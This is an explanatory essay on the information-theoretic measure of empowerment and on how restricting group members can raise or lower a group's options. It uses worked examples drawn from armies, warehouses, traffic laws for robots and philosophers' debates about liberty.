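# When a group gains options while its members lose them

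## What empowerment means for one agent and for a group

A soldier marching in formation has almost no choices of his own, because his officers set his pace, his direction and his distance from the man in front. But his army can hold a bridge or surround a town, which a crowd of the same size with the same rifles could not do. People say similar things of ant colonies, firms and strong states, where the whole seems to gain options while its members lose them. Whether this is true depends on whose options we count and how we count them. One measure, called empowerment, comes from research on robots and artificial life. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next.

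Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure while looking for a general-purpose goal that would suit any organism. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and they saw one thing behind all three: each opens up more possibilities. Simply counting the actions an agent can take would miss this, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to several. So they turned to information theory and defined empowerment as

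E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and p(a) is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, which is the average number of bits that someone who sees only the outcome learns about the action. It equals the uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum over p(a) is called the channel capacity, and it is the most information the agent's actions can transmit through its body and surroundings to its senses. If nothing the agent does affects what it senses, its empowerment is zero.

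### Four doors

A person in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, can choose any of four outcomes with certainty, so his empowerment is log2 4 = 2 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach.

If the fourth door sticks half the time and leaves him in the hall, his empowerment is still 2 bits. The formula doesn't account for whether he gets into the room, and anyone who finds him in the hall can infer that he tried the fourth door, so the outcome still identifies his choice.

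The loss appears once he can also choose to stay in the hall. If all four doors work, he has five certain outcomes, or 2.32 bits. If one door sometimes sticks, a man in the hall may have chosen to stay or may have failed to leave, and the capacity falls to log2 4.25, about 2.09 bits. The sticking door therefore adds only the equivalent of a quarter of an option. To reach that capacity, he would have to try the sticking door 2 times in 17, use each good door 4 times in 17, and stay 3 times in 17.

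### How far ahead, and which differences count

Computing such a number requires two choices, and both can change it a great deal. The first is the horizon, the number of steps ahead at which one counts outcomes. Salge and colleagues illustrate it with a maze of a hundred cells, in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. At a horizon of one step, a prisoner whose walls are just over a step away scores the same as someone in an open field. At five steps, the cells range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 reachable cells to about 46. At a hundred steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log2 100 = 6.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

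*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that this choice of horizon is arbitrary, and describes small decision problems in which two positions have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives more control over the path. Counting whole paths instead of end points might deal with such cases, but the choice of horizon would still be arbitrary. Our soldier has almost nothing to decide in the next hour, but over ten years he will have left the army and chosen a trade.

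The second choice is the outcome description, which specifies the features of the future that count as different outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The outcome is the same if only the visible page counts, but different if the feel of the hand counts too. They treat outcomes as different only if the agent can perceive the difference. Salge and colleagues show the effect of this rule in a grid world with a box that the agent can push. An agent that cannot perceive the box has the same empowerment everywhere. If it can sense where the box is, its empowerment rises near the box, even though it can do the same things as before.

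That answer is awkward for groups, since an army has no single pair of eyes, so somebody has to choose which outcomes count. A private may have almost no empowerment over who holds a town but may have several bits over where he spends his evening off. A claim that the group's empowerment rose while its members' fell means little if the group was scored on towns and the members on evenings off, so any such comparison has to state which outcomes it used for each.

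### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment takes the best possible choice of actions, and few agents choose that way. Effective empowerment drops the maximum. It is the information that actions carry into outcomes under the way the agent really behaves:

E_eff = I(A; S′), with A drawn from the agent's actual behaviour

A man who can choose among four doors has 2 bits of empowerment, but if he always takes the first, he has no effective empowerment. If he takes the four doors one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth of the time, he has 1.75 bits of effective empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference with a hiker. She has high empowerment on the summit, where every trail is still open, and she exercises effective empowerment when she goes down by different trails. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*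 (2026) states formally that effective empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment, which depends on the situation, the laws of the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's habits.

Researchers often use the lower figure because they can estimate it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses it because a machine assisting a person sees samples of what that person does, but not of what a more capable person might do. Effective empowerment is easy to confuse with empowerment proper. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) define the effective version and illustrate it with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They credit the key-holder with more effective empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. But under their formula, a key that its holder never uses adds nothing, so the example fits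 empowerment proper.

The difference between empowerment and effective empowerment is large for the soldier. Discipline makes his behaviour predictable, which directly lowers his effective empowerment. Its effect on his empowerment is less clear. He can still disobey under threat of court martial, and a prison cell is one more distinguishable outcome. But the threat can also merge outcomes. If deserting, arguing and sitting down in the road all lead to the same cell, they count as one option instead of three at a horizon of a month.

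A calculation in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) shows how much the two measures can differ. It uses the Ising model, a physicist's model of a magnet, in which each site on a grid points up or down and tends to line up with its four neighbours. The calculation treats each site as an agent that can flip or not flip and that senses how well it agrees with those neighbours. A site has 1 bit of empowerment unless its neighbours are evenly split, in which case it has none because flipping changes nothing it can sense. As the pull towards alignment grows, average empowerment rises towards 1 bit, because flipping a site in a uniform block always changes how well it agrees with its neighbours. But hardly any site ever flips when the pull is strong, so effective empowerment must be close to zero. A magnet is a poor model of an army in most respects,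 but anyone who says that members of a rigid formation have lost their empowerment should say which of the two quantities they mean.

Neither quantity measures welfare. A person who can choose among 1,024 wallpapers has 10 bits, and one who can decide whether to take a life-saving medicine has 1. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this: an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer to give them unlimited influence over things that serve none of their possible goals. Having an option also differs from having a right. A conscript may have a legal right to refuse an unlawful order but no practical means of refusing, while a burglar is able to enter a house he has no right to enter. Bits also don't measure how much someone changes the world.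 A lock-keeper who opens the same sluice every night floods the fields each time, but his effective empowerment is zero because his action never varies.

Some proposals for AI systems therefore replace empowerment with goal-attainment power, which measures how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably. Unlike empowerment, it requires a list of candidate goals. It would give the sticking door a lower score for every attempt that failed.

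### Three readings for a group

The empowerment of a group could be defined in at least three ways, and a small example shows how they differ. Two people sit by a fire. Each can add one log or none, and the outcome is the total number of logs added (zero, one or two). Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv analyse exactly this structure in abstract form in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*.

Summed empowerment adds up the members' individual figures:

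E_sum = Σᵢ max over p(aᵢ) of I(Aᵢ; S′), with the other members' behaviour held fixed

If we calculate each person's empowerment by assuming the other adds nothing, each has 1 bit and the sum is 2, but the fire has only three possible outcomes, which can hold at most 1.58 bits. If we instead assume the other decides by tossing a coin, a single log on the fire could have come from either person, so each has half a bit and the sum is 1. Adding up the individual figures therefore doesn't measure what the members could bring about together.

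Joint empowerment treats the members as the limbs of a single body, with one planner choosing every action:

E_joint = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′)

For the fire this is log2 3, or 1.58 bits. The planner achieves this by making "both" and "neither" more common than two independent people would. If the two choose separately, they can reach at most 1.5 bits, and Capdepuy and colleagues call this maximum the total capacity. The gap is small here, and it vanishes where members cannot interfere with each other. In another of their examples, two agents on a line may each step left, step right or stay. When the agents stand two tiles apart, they have nine joint outcomes, or 3.17 bits, with or without coordination. When they stand next to each other, they block some of each other's moves, which leaves six outcomes, giving 2.58 bits with coordination and 2.5 without. Capdepuy and colleagues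 sampled from a space of about 1.5 million simple two-agent cases and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity. They did not prove that limit, and their cases cover a single step with two actions for each agent.

The trouble with joint empowerment is its planner. A planner who could choose every man's action would do as well with a crowd as with an army, given the same men and the same rifles. What the army has and the crowd lacks is a way of reaching a decision and getting it carried out. The third reading, which has no settled name in the literature and which one can call command empowerment, measures that:

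E_com = max over p(d) of I(D; S′), where p(s′ | d) = Σₐ p(a | d) p(s′ | a)

D is the group's decision, whether it comes from a leader, a vote or a signal. The factor p(a | d) is the probability that members take actions a under decision d, and p(s′ | a) is the probability that those actions lead to outcome s′. Suppose one of the two people by the fire gives the orders. With perfect obedience and a free choice among none, one and two logs, command empowerment equals joint empowerment, 1.58 bits. It can never exceed joint empowerment, because the decision affects the world only through members' actions. If the only signals are "both" and "neither", it drops to 1 bit. If each person also follows the signal only nine times in ten, independently of the other, it drops to 0.74 bits. If instead one person ignores all signals and tosses a coin while the other obeys, it is half a bit, the same as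 the other had on his own.

Capdepuy and colleagues come close to this third reading when they give both agents a common signal to act on. They prove that, after subtracting the information already in the signal, two coordinated agents put no more information into the world than two independent agents could. In the fire example, then, the increase from 1.5 to 1.58 bits must come from the signal. Whoever sets the signal holds the control this increase represents, and a member who merely follows it gains none.

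### What the others are assumed to be doing

In the fire example, an individual's calculated empowerment fell from 1 bit to half a bit when only the guess about his companion changed. The effect is larger for a staircase lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs, which is on when the two switches differ. If the person upstairs leaves her switch alone, the person downstairs has full control of the lamp, or 1 bit. If she flips hers at random, he has no control, because the lamp is on half the time whatever he does. Summed empowerment is therefore 2 bits if we assume that each person's companion leaves the switch alone, and zero if we assume that the companion flips it at random. Joint empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

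Published work fills this gap in different ways. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats everyone else's actions as noise in the channel between an agent's actions and their effects, and lets all the agents adjust until none can raise its empowerment by changing alone. Yang and colleagues hold everyone to their actual behaviour and ask how much one person's empowerment changes when a machine that assists somebody else acts differently. The first approach suits agents who all pursue their own control, and the second suits questions about harm to a particular person.

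Other agents can raise an agent's empowerment as well as lower it. In an earlier experiment, described in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two agents on a small grid and gradually enlarged their bodies so that they obstructed each other more. Each agent's own empowerment rose with the obstruction and fell again only when the two could hardly move. The amounts were tiny, under two hundredths of a bit, and the experimenters could not fully explain how the constraint produced the gain. The soldier's empowerment could likewise be high or low, depending on how the others respond. Stepping out of line gives him a real choice of where to be in an hour if his comrades would march on regardless, but almost none if the men on either side would pull him back.

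## How limiting members can widen what a group can do

In one sense, an army that forbids its soldiers to leave the line only loses options. Any manoeuvre it can perform under the rule would also be possible without it, if every soldier happened to do the right thing. A short proof shows that such a rule cannot raise joint empowerment, which is measured for a planner who chooses everyone's actions.

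Let F be the full set of combinations of actions open to the members, and let R be the reduced set left after a rule removes some of them. Suppose the world otherwise works as before, so that p(s′ | a), the probability of each outcome given the members' actions, stays the same for every combination that remains. Now take the best set of probabilities for a planner confined to R. A planner with the whole of F could have used the same probabilities, giving each forbidden combination a probability of zero, and his actions would have carried exactly as much information into the outcome. His own best choice is therefore at least as good:

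E_joint(R) ≤ E_joint(F)

The argument holds whether the rule forbids a single action or a combination, such as two sentries leaving the wall at once. It also holds when members respond to events as they go, though the rule then removes strategies instead of actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same step to show why effective empowerment never exceeds empowerment.

The two sides are equal when the forbidden actions were redundant, meaning that the group can still reach the same outcomes without them. A ban that changes nothing else therefore cannot increase joint empowerment, so if the group gains, something else must have changed along with the ban.

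The proof doesn't apply to command empowerment, which is maximized over decisions, because a rule can change how reliably members carry those decisions out. The proof still matters, because command empowerment can never exceed joint empowerment. A rule that doesn't change how the world works can only lower joint empowerment or leave it the same, but it may raise command empowerment. In most groups, command empowerment is well below joint empowerment, and a rule can reduce that gap.

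### Ten members and one decision

A group of ten has a captain, who picks one of four plans. Each member then either carries out his part of the plan or does one of three things of his own. Anyone who sees the outcome can tell which of these four options each member took. The plan succeeds only if all ten do their part, and if even one does not, the outcome gives no information about which plan the captain picked.

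Information theorists call this an erasure channel. The message either arrives intact or disappears, and the receiver knows which has happened. Its capacity is the size of the message multiplied by the probability that it arrives. A choice among four plans is a message of 2 bits. If each member complies nine times in ten, independently of the others, all ten comply about 35% of the time, so

E_com = 2 × 0.9^10 = 0.70 bits

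The figure is 2 × 0.99^10 = 1.81 bits if each member complies 99 times in 100, and 2 bits if compulsion leaves them no alternative.

Each of the ten members starts with 2 bits of empowerment, because each of his four actions leads to a distinguishable outcome, so the group's summed empowerment is 20 bits. This sum depends on what members could do, not on how often they comply. If members are compelled, each has only one action, and his empowerment falls to log2 1, or zero.

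For joint empowerment, the planner chooses the captain's plan as well as the members' actions. The members' actions can combine in 4^10 = 1,048,576 ways, and the one combination in which all ten comply has four possible outcomes instead of one. That makes 1,048,579 outcomes, or slightly more than 20 bits. Under compulsion, only the four plans remain, which gives 2 bits.

One might object that most of those million outcomes concern only individual members and are not something the group brings about. If only the collective task counts, there are five outcomes: four kinds of success and one failure. Joint empowerment then falls from log2 5 = 2.32 bits to 2, because the planner loses the option of failing on purpose.

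| Measure, in bits | Free to refuse, each complies 90% of the time | Free to refuse, each complies 99% of the time | Free to refuse, all always comply | Compelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed empowerment | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Joint empowerment, every outcome counted | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Joint empowerment, only the task counted | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
| Command empowerment | 0.70 | 1.81 | 2 | 2 |

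Only command empowerment shows the effect that people ascribe to armies and firms, where limiting the members widens what the group can do. Compulsion nearly triples command empowerment, from 0.70 to 2 bits. Joint empowerment falls under either description of the outcomes. Summed empowerment falls by 20 bits to zero, so an AI that simply added up individuals' options would count the same change as a loss.

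In the column for members who always comply by choice, the group has the same 2 bits of command empowerment as the compelled group, and the members keep all 20 bits of their own. Compulsion therefore increases the group's command empowerment only if members would not always comply by choice, and the size of the gain depends on how unreliable they would be without it.

Those 2 bits belong to whoever picks the plan, here the captain, whom the summed row leaves out. If the ten voted on the plan instead, each would have some influence over it, even if he had no choice about carrying it out. If a rule gave every member a fixed task that no plan could change, all the figures in the table would be zero, because nobody would be deciding anything.

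Members can lose control without any group gaining it. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading, and measured each agent's control over its own heading. Average individual empowerment fell steadily as the flock lined up. But no leader or vote set the flock's direction, so the decline is not evidence of command empowerment. When each agent instead steered to keep its own empowerment high, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average individual empowerment stayed much higher.

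In a further run with a flock of 100, every agent except the leader steered to raise the leader's empowerment, which did rise. The followers lined up with each other while the leader moved against them, so the leader gained freedom to differ from the flock rather than control over where it went.

Members don't always lose anything by lining up, as the magnet that Chen and Prokopenko analysed shows. The difference between the magnet and a flock of birds probably lies in what happens after a member moves out of line. When a site in the magnet flips, the change registers at once, but when a bird turns away from an aligned flock, its neighbours' pull soon turns it back.

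### Where a real gain comes from

In the ten-member example, the whole gain comes from reliable execution. The need for reliability grows quickly with group size, which is one reason armies drill. A hundred members who each comply 99% of the time give their captain 0.73 bits, hardly more than ten members at 90%. A thousand members would need to reach 99.9% to do as well.

A group can also make its plans more reliable without compulsion, by choosing plans that tolerate some non-compliance. Suppose the plan succeeds whenever at least eight of the ten members do their part. At 90% compliance it then succeeds 93% of the time, and command empowerment is 1.86 bits. That is more than a plan that needs all ten yields at 99% compliance, and no member has lost an option. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, point out that non-compliance may be accidental, as when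 a message fails to arrive. A tolerant plan can still succeed in such cases, whereas a penalty cannot make someone carry out an order they never received.

Members can also become more responsive without losing any actions. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) measured transfer empowerment, or how much one agent's action could determine what another agent does next. This is close to command empowerment, with the follower's action as the outcome. They rewarded simulated agents for high transfer or joint empowerment while training them on three cooperative tasks. These teams learned faster and succeeded more often than teams without the extra reward. In one task, a listener learned to act on a speaker's messages, although it could still have ignored them.

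A result from the study of complex systems might seem to rule out such painless gains. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, measure how much variety a system has at each scale, where larger scales pick out behaviour that more of its parts share. They require their measure to satisfy a sum rule:

Σₙ C(n) = Σᵢ H(xᵢ)

C(n) is the system's complexity at scale n, and H(xᵢ) is the variety, in bits, of what part i does. Ten members with 2 bits of variety each have 20 bits to distribute across scales. If they act independently, all 20 bits are at the scale of a single member. If they move in lockstep, they have 2 bits at each of the ten scales. Large-scale behaviour therefore requires constraints on small-scale behaviour.

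But the constraint is on what members do, while empowerment concerns what they could do. A soldier who performs whichever of four movements his officer calls out shows 2 bits of variety but has no choice about which movement to make. A singer in an amateur choir follows the conductor just as closely but can walk out. The sum rule doesn't distinguish between them. It does explain a drawback missing from the ten-member example: members acting in lockstep have too little variety left to respond to local conditions. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of education policy set entirely at national level, which can't suit towns with different needs. They say it would be just as ineffective for each town to set its own trade policy.

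**Specialisation and equipment** work differently, because they change what actions lead to. Write E(p, F) for joint empowerment when the world works according to p and the members have the full set of actions F. If a reform cuts the actions to R and changes the world's workings from p to q, the total change is

E(q, R) − E(p, F) = [E(q, F) − E(p, F)] + [E(q, R) − E(q, F)]

The proof shows that the second bracket is never positive, so any gain must come from the first bracket, the change from p to q. For example, suppose ten sailors can each attempt four tasks but have practised none of them. Whatever they do, the ship either stays at anchor or drifts, which is 1 bit at a horizon of a week. Each sailor then spends a year at one station, and afterwards the rules let him either work that station or leave it alone. The ship can now reach any of sixteen ports, which is 4 bits, although each sailor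 has two actions instead of four.

The sailors' practice produced that gain, not the rule keeping them at their stations. The restriction makes sense only if the practice requires it, as it may when a sailor who spends a year at the helm can't spend that year learning the sails. An ant whose body has grown to suit one task is restricted permanently. But if the owners could have bought an engine that any of the sailors could run, confining them to their stations would have limited them for no benefit.

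**Short-run limits can open long-run options.** Suppose a village can use its grain in eight ways this spring. Seven use it up, and one keeps it as seed. A ban on using up the grain cuts the villagers' options this spring from eight (3 bits) to one (0 bits). Next spring, they will have sixteen choices of what to grow (4 bits) instead of the two (1 bit) they would have had without seed.

This example is consistent with the proof when both years are counted together. Without the ban, the village has 7 × 2 + 16 = 30 possible two-year histories, or 4.91 bits. With it, the village has 16, or 4 bits. The ban reduces what the villagers can do over two years, but gives them more options in the second year if they would otherwise have eaten the seed. Villagers who would have saved it anyway gain nothing. An agent can also impose such a limit on itself. Ji and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot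 for the empowerment of the places it visited, and it climbed to a summit like the one in their hiker example and stayed there.

The remaining source is **a change in what outsiders do**, because outsiders respond to what a group is able to do as well as to what it does. Suppose a firm has four options, one of which is to borrow money and disappear with it. Lenders know this and refuse to lend. If a law makes disappearing impossible, they lend, and the firm can choose among eight projects, which increases its range of options from 2 bits to 3. The lenders have to know about the restriction, since a secret one wouldn't make them any less wary. A publicly known restriction can also hurt the group. For example, an enemy who knows that a garrison may not leave its walls can take its time starving it out.

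Shah and colleagues give a mechanical example of how much another party's behaviour can matter. They joined two motorised pendulums with an elastic cord. A pendulum with a weak motor could not swing itself upright when each acted to raise its own empowerment. When the other pendulum instead acted to raise the weak one's empowerment, the weak one reached the upright position at motor strengths that had previously been too low. Its motor and set of actions were the same in both cases.

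### A rule that gives options back

Members of a group can also block one another's options, so a rule that binds all of them can leave each with more. Suppose ten people work in a warehouse. Each can stay where he is, go to room A, go to room B, or abandon his trolley in the corridor. Abandoned trolleys block the way to rooms C and D, and anyone who sets out for those rooms ends up back where he started. A rule against abandoning trolleys removes one option and opens two, so each person goes from four options to five, or from 2 bits of empowerment to 2.32. The group's summed empowerment rises from 20 bits to 23.2.

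A planner would gain nothing from the rule, because he could have kept the corridor clear without it. The individual figures can rise because each is calculated by taking the other nine people's behaviour as given, and the rule has changed that behaviour.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, worked out rules of this kind for robots that move around a square grid and must not collide. Their simplest example is keeping to the right, which rules out driving on the left but prevents head-on collisions. They also compared two full sets of traffic laws. Under the first, every robot follows the same winding route through every cell of the grid without stopping. Robots that cannot see each other can use this law safely, but on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a robot may need almost a million steps to reach the cell next to it.

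The second law requires robots that can see one cell ahead. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and sets a procedure for entering and leaving the blocks between the lanes. Within those limits, each robot plans its own route. If there are few enough robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take 1,000 steps on an empty grid takes about 3,000, plus smaller terms.

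The two laws also show how empowerment differs from goal-attainment power. A robot under the first law has no choices, so its empowerment is zero bits at every horizon. Yet it passes through every cell in turn, so it will eventually reach any destination. It would therefore get the maximum score on a measure that counts goals reached and does not penalize delay.

Shoham and Tennenholtz describe a general trade-off in which a stricter law lets each agent rely more on the effects of its actions but leaves it fewer actions to choose from. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) proposed choosing the law with the fewest constraints that still lets agents achieve their goals, so that an agent whose abilities or aims change has as much room as possible to adapt. In the warehouse, a rule confining everyone to room A would also clear the corridor, but it would take four options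 from each of them.

All this assumes that people keep the rule. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that agents in this work obey because their designers built them to, and that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else obeys. In the warehouse, if one abandoned trolley isn't enough to block the corridor, a lone rule-breaker has all six options (2.58 bits), while a lone rule-keeper among rule-breakers has only three (1.58 bits). Someone who cared only about his own options would break the rule whatever the others did, and if everybody reasoned that way, they would all be back at 2 bits.

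*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* considers a similar case, in which robots must return shared tools to their place, but the designer of a new robot saves time by having it ignore this rule. The paper proposes programming some of the reliable robots to punish offenders. This reintroduces compulsion, but to protect a rule that leaves each member with more options than it would have if nobody followed the rule.

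### Willing and forced compliance

A worker who could abandon his trolley but never does has the same 2.58 bits as the lone rule-breaker. The corridor is equally clear whether all ten workers keep it clear out of courtesy or a lock on the trolleys does, but each worker has six options in the first case and five in the second.

The gap is wider in the ten-member example, where a member who always does his part but could do otherwise has 2 bits of empowerment, and a member who can do nothing else has none. Complying by choice doesn't reduce a member's empowerment because, as Salge and colleagues explain, the calculation treats the agent as free to choose any action, whatever its actual strategy.

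Willing members may even have more control over the group's task when the others are dependable. Here, a member's control is how much his choice determines whether the plan succeeds. If the other nine each comply 90% of the time, someone else usually spoils the plan, and his control is 0.24 bits. It rises to 0.79 bits if they comply 99% of the time, and to a full bit if they never fail, because he alone then decides whether the plan goes ahead. Compelling all ten members to comply removes that veto from each of them.

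Effective empowerment does not distinguish members who always comply willingly from members who are forced to. If members who don't comply are equally likely to do any of the other three things, the ten members' effective empowerment totals 6.3 bits at 90% compliance and just under 1 bit at 99%. It is zero when all of them always comply, whether willingly or under compulsion. An observer who instead recorded their physical movements as they carried out one plan and then another might find 2 bits per member, but the figure would be the same for willing and forced members.

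The reason is that an action can carry no more information than its own unpredictability:

I(A; S′) ≤ H(A)

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this bound in practice. It describes an assistant that learns to fill in the text a person would predictably have written next, on the grounds that writing predictable text adds little to the person's effective empowerment. This is sensible for boilerplate. But a man who always keeps his promises is also predictable, so by this measure he would lose nothing if someone removed his power to break them.

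Researchers therefore can't tell from records of behaviour alone how much freedom the members of an obedient group have. Salge and colleagues likewise say that observing actions and outcomes together is not enough to understand any channel between them, and that one has to intervene on the action and see what follows. Researchers can seldom order a soldier to disobey, but they can look for soldiers, workers and citizens who refused, and find out what happened to them and to the plan.

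## Whether one agent's control must come at another's expense

In the warehouse, a rule against abandoning trolleys gave all ten workers more options at once. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that freedom can't grow in this way, because every freedom that one person gains makes other people unfree to do the same thing, so the total in a society never changes. If the same were true of empowerment, members of a group could gain control only from each other or from outsiders, and someone else would have to gain whatever control soldiers lose.

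Steiner proposed the idea in *How Free* (1983), where he asks how anyone could compare the liberty of a poor Appalachian farmer with that of an inmate in a comfortable modern prison. He developed it in a book, *An Essay on Rights* (1994). A long review, *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), goes through most of the steps of his argument.

Steiner's argument starts from a narrow idea of unfreedom, in which a person is unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible. An uncrossable river therefore makes no one unfree. Steiner then counts particular acts, each with its own time, place and objects. "Fetching a beer" is too general, because a man may be free to fetch the can in his own refrigerator but not the one in his neighbor's.

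Each particular act needs physical things, if only a place to stand. Garner (2006), in *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty*, summarises Steiner's point that someone is free to act only if they already possess those things or could count on possessing them if they chose to act. Since two people can't possess the same thing at the same time, it follows that only one person at a time can be free to do any particular act. Steiner writes that Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete for the 1990 Wimbledon title, but they can't both have been free to win it.

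From this he derives what he calls the Law of Conservation of Liberty, under which the total liberty of everybody taken together can neither rise nor fall. In the review's example, each can of beer I put in my refrigerator makes me free to fetch it and my neighbour unfree to do so. A conquering army can still raise its own side's total by lowering the other side's.

With ten neighbours, though, one new can makes one freedom and nine unfreedoms, so the books balance only under a suitable way of scoring. The simplest is to score each person by the share of all these particular acts that he is free to do. If there are K acts, exactly one person is free to do each, and person i is free to do fᵢ of them, the scores add up to

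Σᵢ fᵢ / K = K / K = 1

for any K. A hundred new cans may change the shares, but the sum would be 1 even if everybody's refrigerator were suddenly full. The reviewer wondered whether people couldn't at least have more options than before, and Steiner's answer was that "unoptions" would grow to match.

Empowerment counts what an agent can bring about, with no such denominator, so it doesn't fall merely because the neighbours have more food. It also reflects limits that nobody imposed. A man who accidentally locks himself in a cell isn't unfree in Steiner's sense, but his empowerment is as low as any other prisoner's, and a bridge raises the empowerment of everybody who lives by the river.

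Some losses of control look like transfers. In a footnote, Steiner quotes Marx, who wrote in 1842 that press freedom exists even in a country with censorship, because the censor exercises it every day. Measured in bits, however, the censor's gain needn't equal the editor's loss. An editor who can print any one of eight articles has 3 bits. If a censor stops them all, the editor has 0 bits, but the censor has only 1, because the censor can only pass or stop whatever the editor submits.

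The premise that only one person can be free to do a particular act is also open to doubt. The review replies to the Wimbledon example that Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede a match between them, since neither in fact stopped the other, although they couldn't both have conceded it. Steiner's claim holds if we test each man's freedom by supposing that the other is attempting the same thing, but fails if we take the other's actual behaviour as given, just as a passenger is free to take a bus seat because nobody else is going to take it. The same problem arose with the staircase lamp, where a person's control was 1 bit or none depending on what his companion did.

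Ian Carter, who studied with Steiner, rejects the idea of a fixed total in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he explains that a group's total can rise or fall with how we understand property rights, with scarcity, and with how readily people cooperate and use things up. Suppose ten neighbours share a rowing boat and each takes it out once a month, so each can have it almost whenever he likes. If one of them bought it and chained it up, the other nine would lose that access, and he would gain only the few days when someone else had wanted it. If he burned it for firewood, all ten would lose the use of the boat and nobody would gain it. Steiner's shares would still add up to 1, but they would cover a smaller set of acts.

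Carter also suggests why Steiner holds on to the fixed total. Steiner wants a theory of justice that makes no claim about what is good for people. If the total can't change, justice only concerns how to divide it. If the total can change, equal shares are not enough, because a distribution that gave everyone equally little freedom would count as perfectly just. The theory would have to add the claim that more freedom is better than less.

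### A ceiling on shared control

Steiner's view does have a counterpart in information theory, but a weaker one. Agents who act on the same outcome share a limited supply of control over it. If they choose their actions independently, then

Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; S′) ≤ I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′) ≤ log2 K

where K is now the number of distinguishable outcomes. The left-hand side is the members' effective empowerment added up. It can't exceed the information that all their actions together carry into the outcome, because someone who already knows what the others did learns at least as much about one member's action from the outcome as someone who doesn't. And the outcome can't hold more than log2 K bits. (If members copy each other, the first inequality can fail, because the same bit then appears in several members' figures.)

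A match with two possible winners allows at most 1 bit of control in total. If one player's choices determine the result, the other's have no effect, so one player's control does come at the other's expense. But agents can have less control than the limit allows. If two people on a staircase each have a switch for the same lamp and both flip their switches at random, neither has any control over the lamp, even though 1 bit is available.

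The upper limit on the agents' combined control can also change. Capdepuy and colleagues studied two agents on a line, which have less combined control when they stand side by side because they block some of each other's moves. If they start one tile further apart, they gain control without taking it from anyone else.

### Ten people and one key

The philosopher G. A. Cohen devised a case in which each member of a group has an option that they can't all use. Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them could, with some effort, unlock the door and leave, but the door will close for good after one person gets out. Nobody tries to leave. Cohen used this case in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) to argue that workers under capitalism may each be free to rise out of their class while the class as a whole is not.

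The outcome here is a list of who has left. If the other nine stay put, each prisoner can bring about two outcomes, so he has 1 bit, and summed empowerment is 10 bits. But the ten together have only eleven possible outcomes, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does. Joint empowerment is therefore log2 11 = 3.46 bits. The sum is almost three times as large because it adds ten figures, each calculated on the assumption that a different nine prisoners stay put.

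Suppose instead that the other nine prisoners all rush for the key, and that everyone who rushes is equally likely to reach it first. A prisoner who tries to leave then succeeds one time in ten, and his empowerment falls to log2(1 + 0.1 × 0.9^9) = 0.055 bits. If we make the same assumption for each prisoner in turn, summed empowerment is 0.55 bits. Joint empowerment is still 3.46 bits, because a planner could send out any one of them or keep them all inside.

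Changing the example shows how loosely the two figures are connected.

| Ten people, figures in bits | Summed empowerment if the others do nothing | Joint empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can take the key, but only one can leave | 10 | 3.46 |
| The door stays open for everyone | 10 | 10 |
| One prisoner decides who leaves, if anyone | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Ten telephone subscribers share three lines | 10 | 7.46 |
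| Only all ten together can lift a piano | 0 | 1 |

Opening the door for everyone raises the prisoners' joint empowerment from 3.46 bits to 10 but doesn't change the sum of their individual empowerment, so the group's options can't be calculated from the members'. If one prisoner decides who leaves instead, the group keeps its original eleven outcomes, but he has all 3.46 bits and the other nine have none, so the members' options can't be calculated from the group's either.

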